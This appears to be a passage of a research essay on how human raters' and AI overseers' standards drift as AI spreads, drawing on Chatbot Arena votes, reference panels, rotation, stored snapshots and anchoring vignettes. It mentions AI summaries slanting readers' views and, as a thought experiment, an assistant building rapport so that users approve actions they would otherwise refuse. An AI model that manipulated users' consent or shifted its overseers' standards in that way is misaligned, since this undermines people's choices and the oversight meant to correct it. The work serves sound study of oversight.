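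Comparing returning voters with newcomers would have revealed some of the drift. If returning voters moved 1.90 points a month and newcomers moved 1.25, newcomers had absorbed about two thirds of the drift, and the gap between the groups would show only the other third. This is a rough calculation, since the two figures come from different samples.

The harsher votes don't seem to be a brief reaction to seeing a good answer. The site chooses which models each voter sees, so Chen and colleagues could check whether people voted more harshly just after seeing a strong one, and found that they did not.

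### The ranking held while the bar moved

When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. That proportion showed no trend in 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

Rounded figures show what this means for one typical set of 100 votes:

| | January 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model wins | 43 | 33 |
| Weaker model wins | 21 | 17 |
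| Tie | 19 | 19 |
| Both are bad | 17 | 31 |

The stronger model still wins about two votes for every one that the weaker model wins, but the share of comparisons in which voters found neither answer good enough has changed. In the terms used earlier, the voters' threshold moved but their ranking did not.

The site's public leaderboard could not have shown this change. LMArena explains that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. It sets the scale by fixing the score of Mixtral, an older open-weight model, at 1114, so that score stays the same even if voters become harsher towards every model.

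The evidence for a stable ranking has limits too. In 2023 the stronger model's share of the wins fell by as much as 9.4 points before levelling off, although there were few votes and few models then. The figure also pools all the pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out. It covers about seven months in which the ranking was steady, which is weak evidence of whether people's preferences would hold for ten years.

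A developer who trains only on people's choices between two answers could therefore pool those choices from early and late 2024 fairly safely, but could not do the same with verdicts on whether an answer is acceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest collecting both a forced choice between the answers and a separate verdict on whether each is acceptable every time.

### Using unchanged models to correct the scores

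A company that tracked votes on its own model would probably have thought the model was getting worse. Of the 18 fixed models with enough votes to check, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. The average rise was 1.40 points a month.

Chen and colleagues showed how to remove most of this apparent decline. For each model, they estimated how much harsher voters had become by each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted that increase from the rejection rate for the model's own pairs. Suppose voters rejected a model's pairs 10% of the time at first and 20% a year later, while rejections of other unchanged pairs rose by 9 points. The corrected rate is 11%, so the model has barely declined.

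After this correction, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Because Chen and colleagues never used a model's own votes to estimate its correction, the result is good evidence that nearly all the models shared the drift.

The correction removes anything that affected all the models in the same month, whether or not it came from the voters. If everyone had started asking harder questions, it would have removed that effect too. So its success shows that the change was shared, but not what caused it. Chen and colleagues note that a stored prompt with its stored answers would be a stricter reference than an unchanged model, because the model still has to answer new prompts.

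Software engineers use a similar method when the judge is an AI model. Companies often have one model score another's answers, and when scores fall, they need to know whether the product got worse or the judge changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. If those scores change, the judge has changed. In one test, the method detected a silent change to the judge in all 60 runs.

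Li also found that a common way of monitoring judges, repeating a statistical test over a sliding window after every new score, gave false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. A laboratory that rechecks its overseers every week could also get false alarms, since each check is another chance to mistake noise for drift.

Researchers can use an unchanged reference to correct past scores, but this doesn't change the raters' standards. Voters on the site would have gone on rejecting answers they once accepted, however well the researchers adjusted the totals. Likewise, correcting last month's scores wouldn't change how overseers decide whether to release a product tomorrow, unless someone also adjusted the threshold for approval.

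### Why standards rose

Chen and colleagues explain this with adaptation-level theory, an old idea in psychology that people judge a thing against everything similar they have experienced. As people used better AI, an answer that would have impressed them in 2023 became ordinary, even for those visiting the site for the first time.

The data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody recorded how much AI each voter had used. The average quality of the models on the site also rose in almost a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would give people stronger or weaker AI to work with and then have everyone rate the same stored answers.

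If the explanation is right, AI moved a population's standard by improving, without persuading anyone. This would still be shared drift, but the process differs from the one in the job-loss example, where overseers learn from an AI to see a comforting omission as kindness. The votes don't show whether people became more or less strict about honesty. People might have become harder to impress and also easier to reassure.

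A higher standard may also be better. Chen and colleagues argue that platforms should not remove all drift, because if people's needs have really grown, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. They recommend reporting two scores, one using a fixed standard and one using today's.

Some changes in standards come from learning. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes developers who kept revising their criteria as they graded AI outputs, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. The paper compares these developers to teachers who adjust a marking scheme after seeing students' common errors. A teacher can regrade the first essays, but correcting early grades is harder once a developer has trained a model on them.

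The votes in the study also end in August 2024, when the best models were far weaker than today's, and the voters were volunteers with an interest in AI. Newer data could extend the study. By May 2025, the site, now called Arena, had collected more than three million votes. LMArena's 2025 release of 140,000 conversations includes the text of the prompts and answers, which would let researchers compare votes on matching prompts.

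### Smaller studies of raters

Other recent studies have checked raters by giving them the same item twice, with less clear results. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know it would be repeated.

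The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so chance could explain the rise. The importance that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other criteria did not change significantly, which fits the pattern on Chatbot Arena.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues had adjusted the AI system to match the first ratings. Its new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than its old ones, but after they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16. They conclude that the improvement was only apparent. The interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain as large as the original one is still possible. Each person re-rated only one idea, so the correction adds a lot of noise.

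For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences from research papers as annoying or not, with 80 hidden repeats to check for drift. One labeller's rate of "annoying" for the same kind of paper rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. On the repeats, this person changed two labels to "annoying" and none the other way. Even if the whole rise was drift, 80 repeats would have produced only three or four such changes, so two changes neither confirm drift nor rule it out.

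Raters' judgments can also drift on some questions but not others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed 1,996 people who talked to AI for a month. Over the weeks, they rated an AI that sought a relationship with them as less engaging and likeable, but their ratings of its helpfulness stayed about the same. They may have enjoyed the conversations less rather than changed their standards. Laboratories therefore have reason to check each kind of judgment separately.

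### When ratings drift upwards

Raters on online labour markets have drifted the other way. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%.

The freelancers may have improved, so Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of what employers thought. They trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from the wording, then applied it to later reviews. The wording became more positive, but the stars rose much faster. They estimate that more than half of the increase in stars over six years came from lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

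This drift seems to happen because a three-star rating can ruin a freelancer's prospects when most others have five stars, so employers avoid giving one and the average rises further. For ten months the website also collected private ratings, which freelancers and other employers could not see. The private ratings fell while the public ones for the same jobs rose. When the website began publishing averages of the private ratings, those started to rise too.

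Voters on Chatbot Arena risked nothing by rejecting an answer. An overseer in a company may be more like the employers on the labour market, if a rejection delays a launch or causes trouble for a colleague. Two groups of raters could therefore drift in opposite directions even if they used the same AI.

Newcomers can offset drift that raters pick up on the job, but not drift they have already picked up elsewhere. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) tested reworded rating scales on an online labour market for 90 days. Clients who gave many ratings became more generous, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings, but the overall average did not visibly rise. According to the paper, ratings should stay low as long as new clients keep arriving, though norms could shift over a longer time. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, new voters arrived with a changed standard.

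## What happens to panels, rotation and snapshots when everyone is exposed?

Panels, rotation and snapshots no longer reliably reveal shared drift, although they still catch drift that affects only one person, team or AI system. Members of a reference panel absorb AI's influence from the people and texts around them. Newcomers have already absorbed it before they join, and it affects how people reading a snapshot interpret the old judgments.

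### Finding people who will do without AI

To set up a reference panel, the laboratory has to find people willing to give up AI, and that is getting harder.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem while studying programmers. In the first half of 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August it started a second experiment, in which 57 developers listed the tasks they planned to do. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task and compared the times.

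In February 2026, METR reported that the new data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

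Developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the comparison probably understated its benefit. For developers who had also taken part in the first study, AI appeared to cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger for the developers and tasks that were missing.

Attachment to AI was one cause, but METR says that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed too. It judged that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. The study measured productivity, so it doesn't show whether anyone's values changed. But a comparison group that METR could recruit in early 2025 had become hard to recruit within a year.

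METR is now redesigning the study and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and tasks set by METR. Another option is to have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but METR expects this would make a representative group even harder to find. A reference panel is close to that last design, except that its members would have to give up AI for years, at home as well as at work.

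The laboratory could instead recruit people who already avoid AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. The remaining half of adults are not a random sample. According to The Next Web (2026), 60% of non-users said they lacked interest, rather than access or skill. Pew also found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

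A panel of such people would tend to be older than the overseers and less interested in AI, and might judge an AI's advice differently from the start. The laboratory can allow for that initial difference, but a later change in it could come from the overseers' drift or from the panel's growing dislike of AI.

Panel members also have to keep their promise. The 2025 paper *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* covers the related problem of study participants who let a chatbot answer for them. It cites an experiment in which up to 24% of online workers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to. If panel members did this with the laboratory's cases, their answers would partly reflect the AI's standard.

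*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) is more encouraging. On Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, the researchers detected no AI use after simply asking people to avoid it. On MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, AI use was very high before the researchers tried any countermeasure, and they did not test requests there. Careful recruitment may therefore keep AI out of judging sessions, but it can't show whether panel members use AI the rest of the week.

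### How AI reaches people who avoid it

Search engines expose some people to AI who don't use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, but only 49% used chatbots. At least 11% of adults, more than a fifth of non-users, must therefore read the summaries without using a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that even more people, 77%, come across the summaries at least sometimes.

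AI can also reach people through family and colleagues who use it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how one person's assistant affects other people, describes cases in which someone's private prompts about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation. The review shows that AI use can affect relationships with other people, but not that it changes those people's moral standards.

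Panel members who have never used AI will still read news and send their children to school. In the experiment in which chatbots' summaries of history slightly shifted people's opinions, the 1,912 participants only read short texts about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, according to PsyPost. A teacher or journalist who worked from such a summary could therefore pass on its slant to panel members. Yale University reports that the information in the summaries was accurate, so checking the facts wouldn't remove the slant.

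The influence may also spread through language. Anderson and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure can make a word part of someone's vocabulary even if they did not prefer it at first. They note that AI may only be speeding up changes already under way. Either way, a panel would probably pick up the changes, since its members talk to everyone else.

In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) argue that public discussion of AI can unsettle people's ideas even if they don't use AI themselves. They imagine a household with little direct exposure that still sees advertisements for AI companions and warnings about deepfakes, and hears of machines doing weeks of work in seconds. Its members may start to reconsider what counts as a mind, as evidence or as consent. This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure how far such a household's standards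 would move.

A simulation suggests that a panel's make-up might affect how much AI influences it. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, start from the argument that when millions of people consult the same tools, the tools' output comes to seem normal. They simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. An AI adviser told to stay neutral had considerably more effect in groups of similar people than in mixed groups.

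If real people behaved this way, a panel of like-minded AI avoiders could be easier to influence than a more varied one. But language models played all the people in the simulation, and models may defer to an AI more than humans do. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

### What the laboratory sees when its panel lags behind

Indirect exposure may delay a panel's drift more than it prevents it. Suppose the overseers' standard moves by 0.2 points a year and the panel follows the same path two years later. The gap between them reaches 0.4 points after two years and then stops growing. By year ten, the overseers have gone from 4 to 6 on the job-loss case and the panel from 4 to 5.6.

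With 200 people in each group, a gap of 0.4 points is large enough to raise an alarm. But the gap would hold steady for eight years, and the laboratory might decide that people who avoid AI are just a little stricter. If the drift were half as fast, the gap would settle at 0.2, below the alarm threshold of 0.3, and there might never be a clear warning from the panel.

Such a panel is still good at detecting drift that comes from the overseers' own work. Suppose the laboratory's in-house assistant habitually calls omissions "protective", and the overseers who use it every day move a full point beyond everyone else. The panel will show that extra point on top of the 0.4, as long as that assistant hasn't influenced its members, even if other AI has.

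### Rotation when newcomers have already changed

Rotation limits how much any one person's standard shifts on the job, but newcomers may arrive with a standard that has already shifted, as first-time voters on Chatbot Arena appear to have done.

Suppose the culture moves by 0.2 points a year and the job adds another 0.1. Overseers who stayed for ten years would go from 4 to 7 on the job-loss case. If the laboratory replaces them all every year, those leaving at the end of year ten average 6.1 and the newcomers average 6.0. Rotation has removed nearly all the drift that came from the job, but the culture has still moved the standard by two points.

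The laboratory's own check would look excellent. Every year, the leavers would score the case about 0.1 points higher than the newcomers, well within the noise. A manager could reasonably report that rotation was working as intended.

New recruits may even be more exposed than the people they replace, because they are usually younger, and in Pew Research Center's survey people under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. They may also have been exposed in previous jobs, since 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for work tasks. Recruiting older people might give a less exposed comparison group, but then the laboratory couldn't easily separate the effect of age from the effect of AI.

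Pollak and colleagues suggest that generations may differ in what they take for granted about AI. Older adults met it with a fairly settled idea of the difference between a person and a machine, while younger people grew up with software that talks. If so, a recruit in their twenties might see nothing odd in a conversation where a user treats an AI as a close friend, even though the first overseers marked it as a concern. Pollak and colleagues say the idea needs research, and nobody seems to have published a study of how rotation affects overseers' standards.

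Laboratories can also lose newcomers' independent judgment by training them too soon. If experienced staff spend the first week showing recruits how to score and correcting them until they agree, the recruits' scores will mostly reflect the existing standard. The laboratory would learn more by having recruits score some cases before any training.

Rotation is still useful against local problems. If one team has grown used to a particular AI system's excuses, or a domineering supervisor has pulled its scores upwards, newcomers will disagree with the team. Moving overseers between teams can also reveal these problems if the teams work on different systems or under different supervisors.

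### An old guideline and its new readers

A snapshot's old scores can't change, but present-day staff may not understand the stored material as the original overseers did.

Suppose the laboratory's first guideline forbids "manipulative" advice. The first overseers take this to include influencing someone by hiding a fact the person would want to know. In the job-loss case, they call the cheerful reply to the man's wife manipulative, because she will keep planning around a salary that no longer exists.

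Eight years later, the guideline hasn't changed, but staff understand "manipulative" more narrowly, as exploiting someone for one's own gain. The man only wants to spare his wife some worry, so they see no violation. They follow the guideline conscientiously, and an audit that checks approved answers against it finds no problem.

The audit fails because the auditors read the word "manipulative" the same way the staff do. Stored cases are more informative. If the first overseers marked 60 of the 500 exchanges in the snapshot as manipulative and today's staff mark only 25, the laboratory can see that something has changed. But the lower count could come from a change in the word's meaning, in what the exchanges mean, or in what people are willing to accept.

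### When the words change meaning

If only the use of the word "manipulative" has changed, today's staff may still reject the 35 exchanges they no longer mark, perhaps calling them "evasive" instead. The snapshot would then make it look as if standards had fallen, even though the laboratory was approving the same advice as before. The count could also stay at 60 if staff became more lenient but began using "manipulative" for milder things, which would hide a real drop in standards.

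Words can narrow in meaning without AI's influence. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) gives the example of "queen", which once meant a wife or woman and now means a king's wife or a female sovereign. Words for harm have often broadened instead. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) describes "concept creep", in which words such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" come to cover more kinds of harm and also milder ones, though the evidence for the spread to milder harms is mixed. So "manipulative" might well broaden, and the laboratory's later staff would then seem stricter than the first.

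Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap*, first posted in 2025, that AI systems change the world, so the words people used to write down their values stop fitting it. For example, a developer might train an AI to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later systems can produce clear and convincing explanations that don't match how they reached the answer. "Transparent" could then mean either clear or faithful, and the original instruction doesn't specify which.

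Spizzirri's other example is "consent". At first it means the user explicitly approves an action. If an assistant builds such a rapport with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, it has their consent in the original sense but may have undermined their freedom to choose.

These are thought experiments, not measurements of how people use the words. The distinctions are older than AI, since people have long known that a salesman's explanation can be clear and false. But the distinctions could easily affect a snapshot. Suppose the first overseers rated an AI's explanation 8 for transparency because it was easy to follow, and today's overseers rate it 5 because they can't tell whether it was faithful. The two groups answered different questions, so the three-point fall doesn't measure how much stricter people have become.

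Spizzirri concludes that written values should stay open to revision in response to the process they govern. That would help with new situations, but it is risky if the process also shifts the standards of the people who revise the values. A laboratory that kept updating its definition of "manipulative" to match current usage would lose the old definition as a reference point.

Lawyers have long argued about how to read old texts whose words have changed meaning. Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, argues that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had when it was drafted and ratified, whatever its words come to mean later. For example, the US Constitution promises the states protection against "domestic violence". The phrase now usually means violence within a family, but it originally meant roughly violence within a state, such as an uprising.

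Few readers would make that mistake, because the surrounding text is about invasion and the protection of states. The ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" is a harder case. Solum assumes, for the sake of the example, that the legal scholar John Stinneford is right that "unusual" originally meant contrary to long usage. A modern reader will take it to mean rare. A cruel punishment that was new but widespread would be unconstitutional on the old reading but might not be on the modern one.

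"Manipulative" in the laboratory's guideline is more like "unusual" than "domestic violence", because its newer sense fits the sentence, so readers have no reason to check whether the word once meant something else.

Other scholars doubt that there is always an original meaning to recover. Gedicks, in *The "Fixation Thesis" and Other Falsehoods*, rejects the idea that it exists as a fact about the past, independent of what anyone thinks now. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* accepts that some meanings are beyond dispute, such as the "two" in "two Senators", but points out that the founding generation often disagreed about what a provision meant. The first overseers may have disagreed about "manipulative" too. If so, the laboratory should not look for one correct early reading, and a record of how each overseer scored each case would be more accurate than an agreed definition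 written afterwards.

### When the case changes meaning

Even if the words keep their meaning, the same exchange can be a different act years later. In the first year, the man's wife would assume that he wrote the cheerful message and meant it. If most people later have AI draft their messages and everyone knows it, she might take the same message as a polite formality and ask him again in person. It would then deceive her less, so a higher score might be correct by the first overseers' own standard.

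The snapshot can't separate this from drift. Pollak and colleagues make a similar point about the concepts people apply to AI. It can be hard to tell whether a concept, the things it refers to, or people's criteria for applying it have changed, and all three may be changing together.

### When people explain the gap away

If neither the words nor the case has changed and the overseers have become more lenient, a committee that reviews the two-point gap will probably have become more lenient too.

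The committee's members will find good reasons to distrust the old scores. The first team was small and inexperienced, its guideline was short, and it probably did make mistakes. The committee can also ask the reference panel, which gives the case 5.6, and the latest newcomers, who give it 6. Three current groups then roughly agree and only the old record differs, but this is weak evidence that the laboratory has corrected an early error if all three groups share the drift.

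The committee could also remove the warning by replacing the stored 4 with a 6 as the reference score, because the next comparison would then use the new standard and show no gap.

Solum separates what an old text meant from whether it should still bind anyone, and says the second needs its own justification. The same distinction applies to snapshots. Today's staff could understand exactly what the first overseers meant and still have good reason to reject it, but their own sense that 6 is right is not enough evidence that the 4 was wrong.

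Some courts openly read old words by current standards. The European Court of Human Rights did so in *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), which concerned a 15-year-old on the Isle of Man who received three strokes of a birch rod for assaulting another pupil. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids "degrading" punishment. The judges called the Convention "a living instrument" to be read "in the light of present-day conditions", and held by six votes to one that the birching was degrading.

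Most islanders seem to have supported birching. The island's attorney-general told the European Court of Human Rights that a petition to keep it had collected 31,000 signatures from an electorate of about 45,000. A survey limited to the island would have shown broad agreement. The court looked instead to the penal policies of other European countries, most of which did not use the punishment. This comparison was informative because those countries had not shared the island's standard. If standards had moved in the same direction all over Europe, a court that relied on this comparison would have moved with them.

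The judges also noticed that people can support a punishment and still think it degrading, since some islanders might have believed that birching deterred crime because it was degrading. A laboratory could likewise ask staff separately whether advice is manipulative and whether they would approve it. If they still call the cheerful reply manipulative but now approve it, the word has probably kept its meaning and their tolerance has changed.

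### What snapshots still catch

Many of these problems matter less when a laboratory uses the snapshot to compare people or systems at the same time. If two teams rescore the same 500 exchanges in the same week, both read the old material with today's understanding. A one-point difference between their scores suggests something specific to one team. The laboratory can also find individual overseers whose scores have moved much further than their colleagues'.

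The same approach works for AI systems. The laboratory can ask a new system the same questions an old one answered, mix the new answers with the stored ones, and have the same overseers score them all without knowing which system each came from. If the new answers score lower, the new system is worse by today's standard, even if that standard has drifted.

Short intervals also help, because the meaning of "manipulative" will probably change little in six months. If one team's scores on the snapshot jump by a point in that time, the laboratory should look for a recent cause, such as a new manager or an update to the assistant they use. A slow drift over ten years is much harder to interpret, because the words and the cases have had time to change too.

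## Can records from before the drift serve as anchors?

Records from before the drift can show that a standard has moved, and some can be used to correct today's scores for the change. But people today have to choose, date and interpret the records, so the drift they share can still affect how they use them.

### Four tests

An anchor is a reference point that does not move with the drift it should reveal. Survey researchers can sometimes find one outside the survey. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to one survey method, gives the examples of checking people's claims to have voted against public records, and their accounts of their own health against medical tests. No public record shows how acceptable it is to hide a lost job from one's wife, so an AI laboratory needs a substitute. Four questions can help it choose one:

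- Does the record stay still while the culture moves?
- Can people read it without relying on present-day judgment?
- Does it bear on the judgments that the laboratory wants to check?
- Is it precise enough to show a drift of the expected size?

The rate at which Chatbot Arena voters rejected unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. If overseers drifted that fast, a laboratory that collected 200 independent verdicts at each check would be able to distinguish the drift from chance after about five months.

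Real verdicts are not fully independent, because an event such as a news story can affect all of a week's votes. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error of their trend rose from 0.07 to 0.18. A laboratory that rescored everything in one week could mistake a passing mood for drift, so it should spread the work over several weeks.

None of the likely candidates passes all four tests:

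| Record | Stays still? | Readable without present-day judgment? | Bears on overseers' judgments? | Precise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases that overseers judge again | Yes | The scores are, the reasons partly | Until the cases go stale | Yes |
| Fixed fictional cases that correct other scores | Only if people keep seeing them alike | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if the cases are far apart |
| Archives of text from before chatbots | Yes, if the dates are right | Only for simple questions | Loosely | Rarely |
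| Language models trained only on old text | Yes, apart from leaks | Partly | Loosely | Unknown |
| AI judges that nobody updates | Yes | Yes | For familiar kinds of case | Yes, but errors can look like drift |
| Written principles with decided cases | The text does | Only near the decided cases | Yes | No, they give no scores |

### Judging old cases again

A laboratory can improve on a plain snapshot by storing reasons as well as scores. Each overseer scores a case alone, then writes a few sentences explaining the score and what would change it. Every year the laboratory mixes some of these cases into the normal queue, and staff judge them without knowing which ones are old.

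The first overseers' reasons can help explain a gap between old and new scores. Suppose they gave the cheerful reply to the man's wife a 4 because she would believe it, and added that they would give it a 6 if she was bound to ask him again in person. Ten years later the average score is 6. If wives now do ask again, the 6 follows from the first overseers' standard, but if wives still believe such messages, the standard has changed. A committee could find out which is true by studying how people treat such messages, without deciding whether the reply is acceptable.

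Not every reason will be this useful. People can't foresee everything that would change their minds, and the explanation they write down may not be what led them to the score.

Staff may also remember the old cases, especially if the laboratory trained them on those cases, and so give scores close to the old ones even if their standards have moved. AI systems can have the same problem. *SlopShape* (2026), which compares AI-written company blog posts with human ones from old web archives, warns that a model might recognize a human post only because the post was in its training data. The laboratory should therefore keep its cases out of anything its own AI trains on.

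To check for memorisation, an organisation can keep most of the cases sealed, much as the BIPM does with the prototype kilogram. It might split 500 cases at random into five batches of 100, use one batch every year, and open one of the four sealed batches every five years. If scores after five years have risen by 0.6 points on the yearly batch and 1.0 on the newly opened one, staff have probably learned the old answers to the yearly cases, and 1.0 is the better estimate of the drift. The sealed batches would last 20 years, since staff can see each one fresh only once.

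Outdated prices, products or AI prose can also show staff that a case is old, and they may then judge it differently. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), which tests whether AI can identify AI writing, includes a check that a laboratory could copy. The researchers took 190 documents that mentioned a year, changed every year to 2026, and counted how many of the AI's verdicts switched. They also counted how many switched when the AI judged the unchanged text twice, to measure how much switching was noise.

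The laboratory should write down in advance what makes a case expire, such as a change to a law it mentions. If present-day staff choose which cases to retire, they may retire the ones where the old verdict looks most wrong to them, and those cases best show the drift.

Old cases also can't reveal drift in judgments that nobody was making at the time. If the first overseers judged only written advice, the snapshot contains no verdict on an AI agent that spends a user's money.

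### Correcting scores with fixed fictional cases

People often use the same scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites Amartya Sen's example of Kerala, which has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Reported rates for the same illnesses are higher still in the United States. Going by these reports, Bihar, a poor Indian state, would be the healthiest of the three.

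King and colleagues' remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of a fictional person whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a blog post about the method, gives an example from research on mobility. Respondents rate their own difficulty in moving around, then rate people such as Mary, who jogs four kilometres twice a week. Because every respondent rates the same Mary, if one thinks she has some difficulty and another thinks she has none, they are using the scale differently, and their ratings of themselves need adjusting.

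In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say the fictional people in five vignettes had, including Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

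The simplest version of the correction uses two vignettes. Let y be the rating of the real case, z₁ the same rater's rating of the lower vignette, and z₂ that of the higher one. The corrected position of the real case is

(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

This gives 0 to a case scored the same as the lower vignette and 1 to a case scored the same as the higher one. It removes differences in how leniently people score and how widely they spread their scores.

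In the job-loss example, "invent an employer" could be the lower vignette and "tell her tonight" the higher one. The first overseers rate these 2 and 7, and give the laboratory's AI an average of 5 for its answers to real users. Its corrected position is (5 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.6. Ten years later, overseers rate the same vignettes 4 and 9, and give the current AI an average of 6.5. The raw score has risen, but the corrected position has fallen to (6.5 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.5. On the first overseers' scale, that is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, down from 5, so the AI has got slightly worse.

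One of the method's two assumptions, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real case. Overseers would violate it if they recognized the vignettes as a test and scored them by the official guideline, but scored real answers by their own sense of what is acceptable. King and colleagues recommend asking about the real case first and then presenting the vignettes in random order.

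The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the vignette alike, apart from random error. If later overseers come to see "tell her tonight" as harsh and rate it 5 instead of 7, an answer that they still rate 4 moves from 0.4 to 0.67. The answer appears to have improved, but only the overseers' view of the vignette has changed.

The opposite problem arises if raters judge the vignettes as before but become more lenient about comforting omissions. Ratings of unchanged answers could then rise from 4 to 6, and their corrected position from 0.4 to 0.8. To reduce this risk, the vignettes should raise the same moral issue as the answers whose ratings they correct.

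In King and colleagues' survey, Moses's lack of say was a fact, and respondents differed only in how they described it. People who rate a comforting omission differently may disagree about how bad it is, rather than just use the scale differently. The correction therefore works when overseers' thresholds have moved, but not when their ranking of cases has changed. A laboratory should be especially wary if overseers start ranking the vignettes in a different order.

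Correcting scores with vignettes reduces precision only slightly if the vignettes are far apart on the scale. With 200 people scoring, vignettes at 2 and 7, and a real answer midway between them, the smallest detectable change rises from 0.3 to about 0.37 points. But with vignettes at 2 and 3 and a real answer at 6, the corrected score would be about five times as noisy as the raw one. King and colleagues also describe a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only a random sample of respondents, so most overseers would not have to rate the vignettes.

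### Archives from before chatbots

A laboratory can also look for the old standard in what people wrote before AI prose became common. It could search advice columns from the 2010s to learn whether "manipulative" once covered lies that spare someone's feelings. Staff could also count how many columnists told readers who had hidden a job loss to confess within the week. Counting takes little moral judgment, although someone still has to decide which letters are similar enough to the case.

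Such letters would probably be scarce. If 24 of 30 columnists advised confessing, the share would be 80% with a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show a small drift. Columnists also advised one person in public, whereas an overseer judges an AI that may give the same advice to thousands.

Researchers already use old text as a sample of human writing, with different cutoff dates. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 34,925 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, ending four years before ChatGPT's release. *SlopShape* uses 2,250 company blog posts from web-archive copies dated 2008 to 2022, about three quarters of them from the last three years of that range. Later text is closer to present conditions, but companies were already selling AI writing tools before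 ChatGPT, so some of it may not be purely human.

It can be hard to establish when a text was written. A dataset called *dendro lowbackground* gives each scientific paper a "not after" date and counts the independent bodies that confirm it. For one 2017 paper on quantum computing, only the preprint server that hosts the paper confirms the date, and the record includes a warning that anyone who compromised that server could change it. The dataset estimates a 99.5% probability that a human wrote the paper, with an interval from 85% to 99.7%, based partly on an assumption about how common machine-written text was at the time. The "not after" date may also be much later than the date of writing, since several other papers from 2017 are listed as "not after" 28 February 2019.

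A laboratory could use the same idea to protect its own old verdicts. If it gave copies to two or three outside organizations on the day it filed the verdicts, nobody could later alter the record without being caught.

Text from after 2022 is harder to use. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) finds that about four fifths of the growth in AI-written or AI-edited pages comes from sites on the edges of the web, while the best-connected sites are the least likely to contain such text. A newer archive limited to the best-connected sites would contain less AI text, but still some. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* reports that a commercial detector labelled 188 of 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026 as AI-written.

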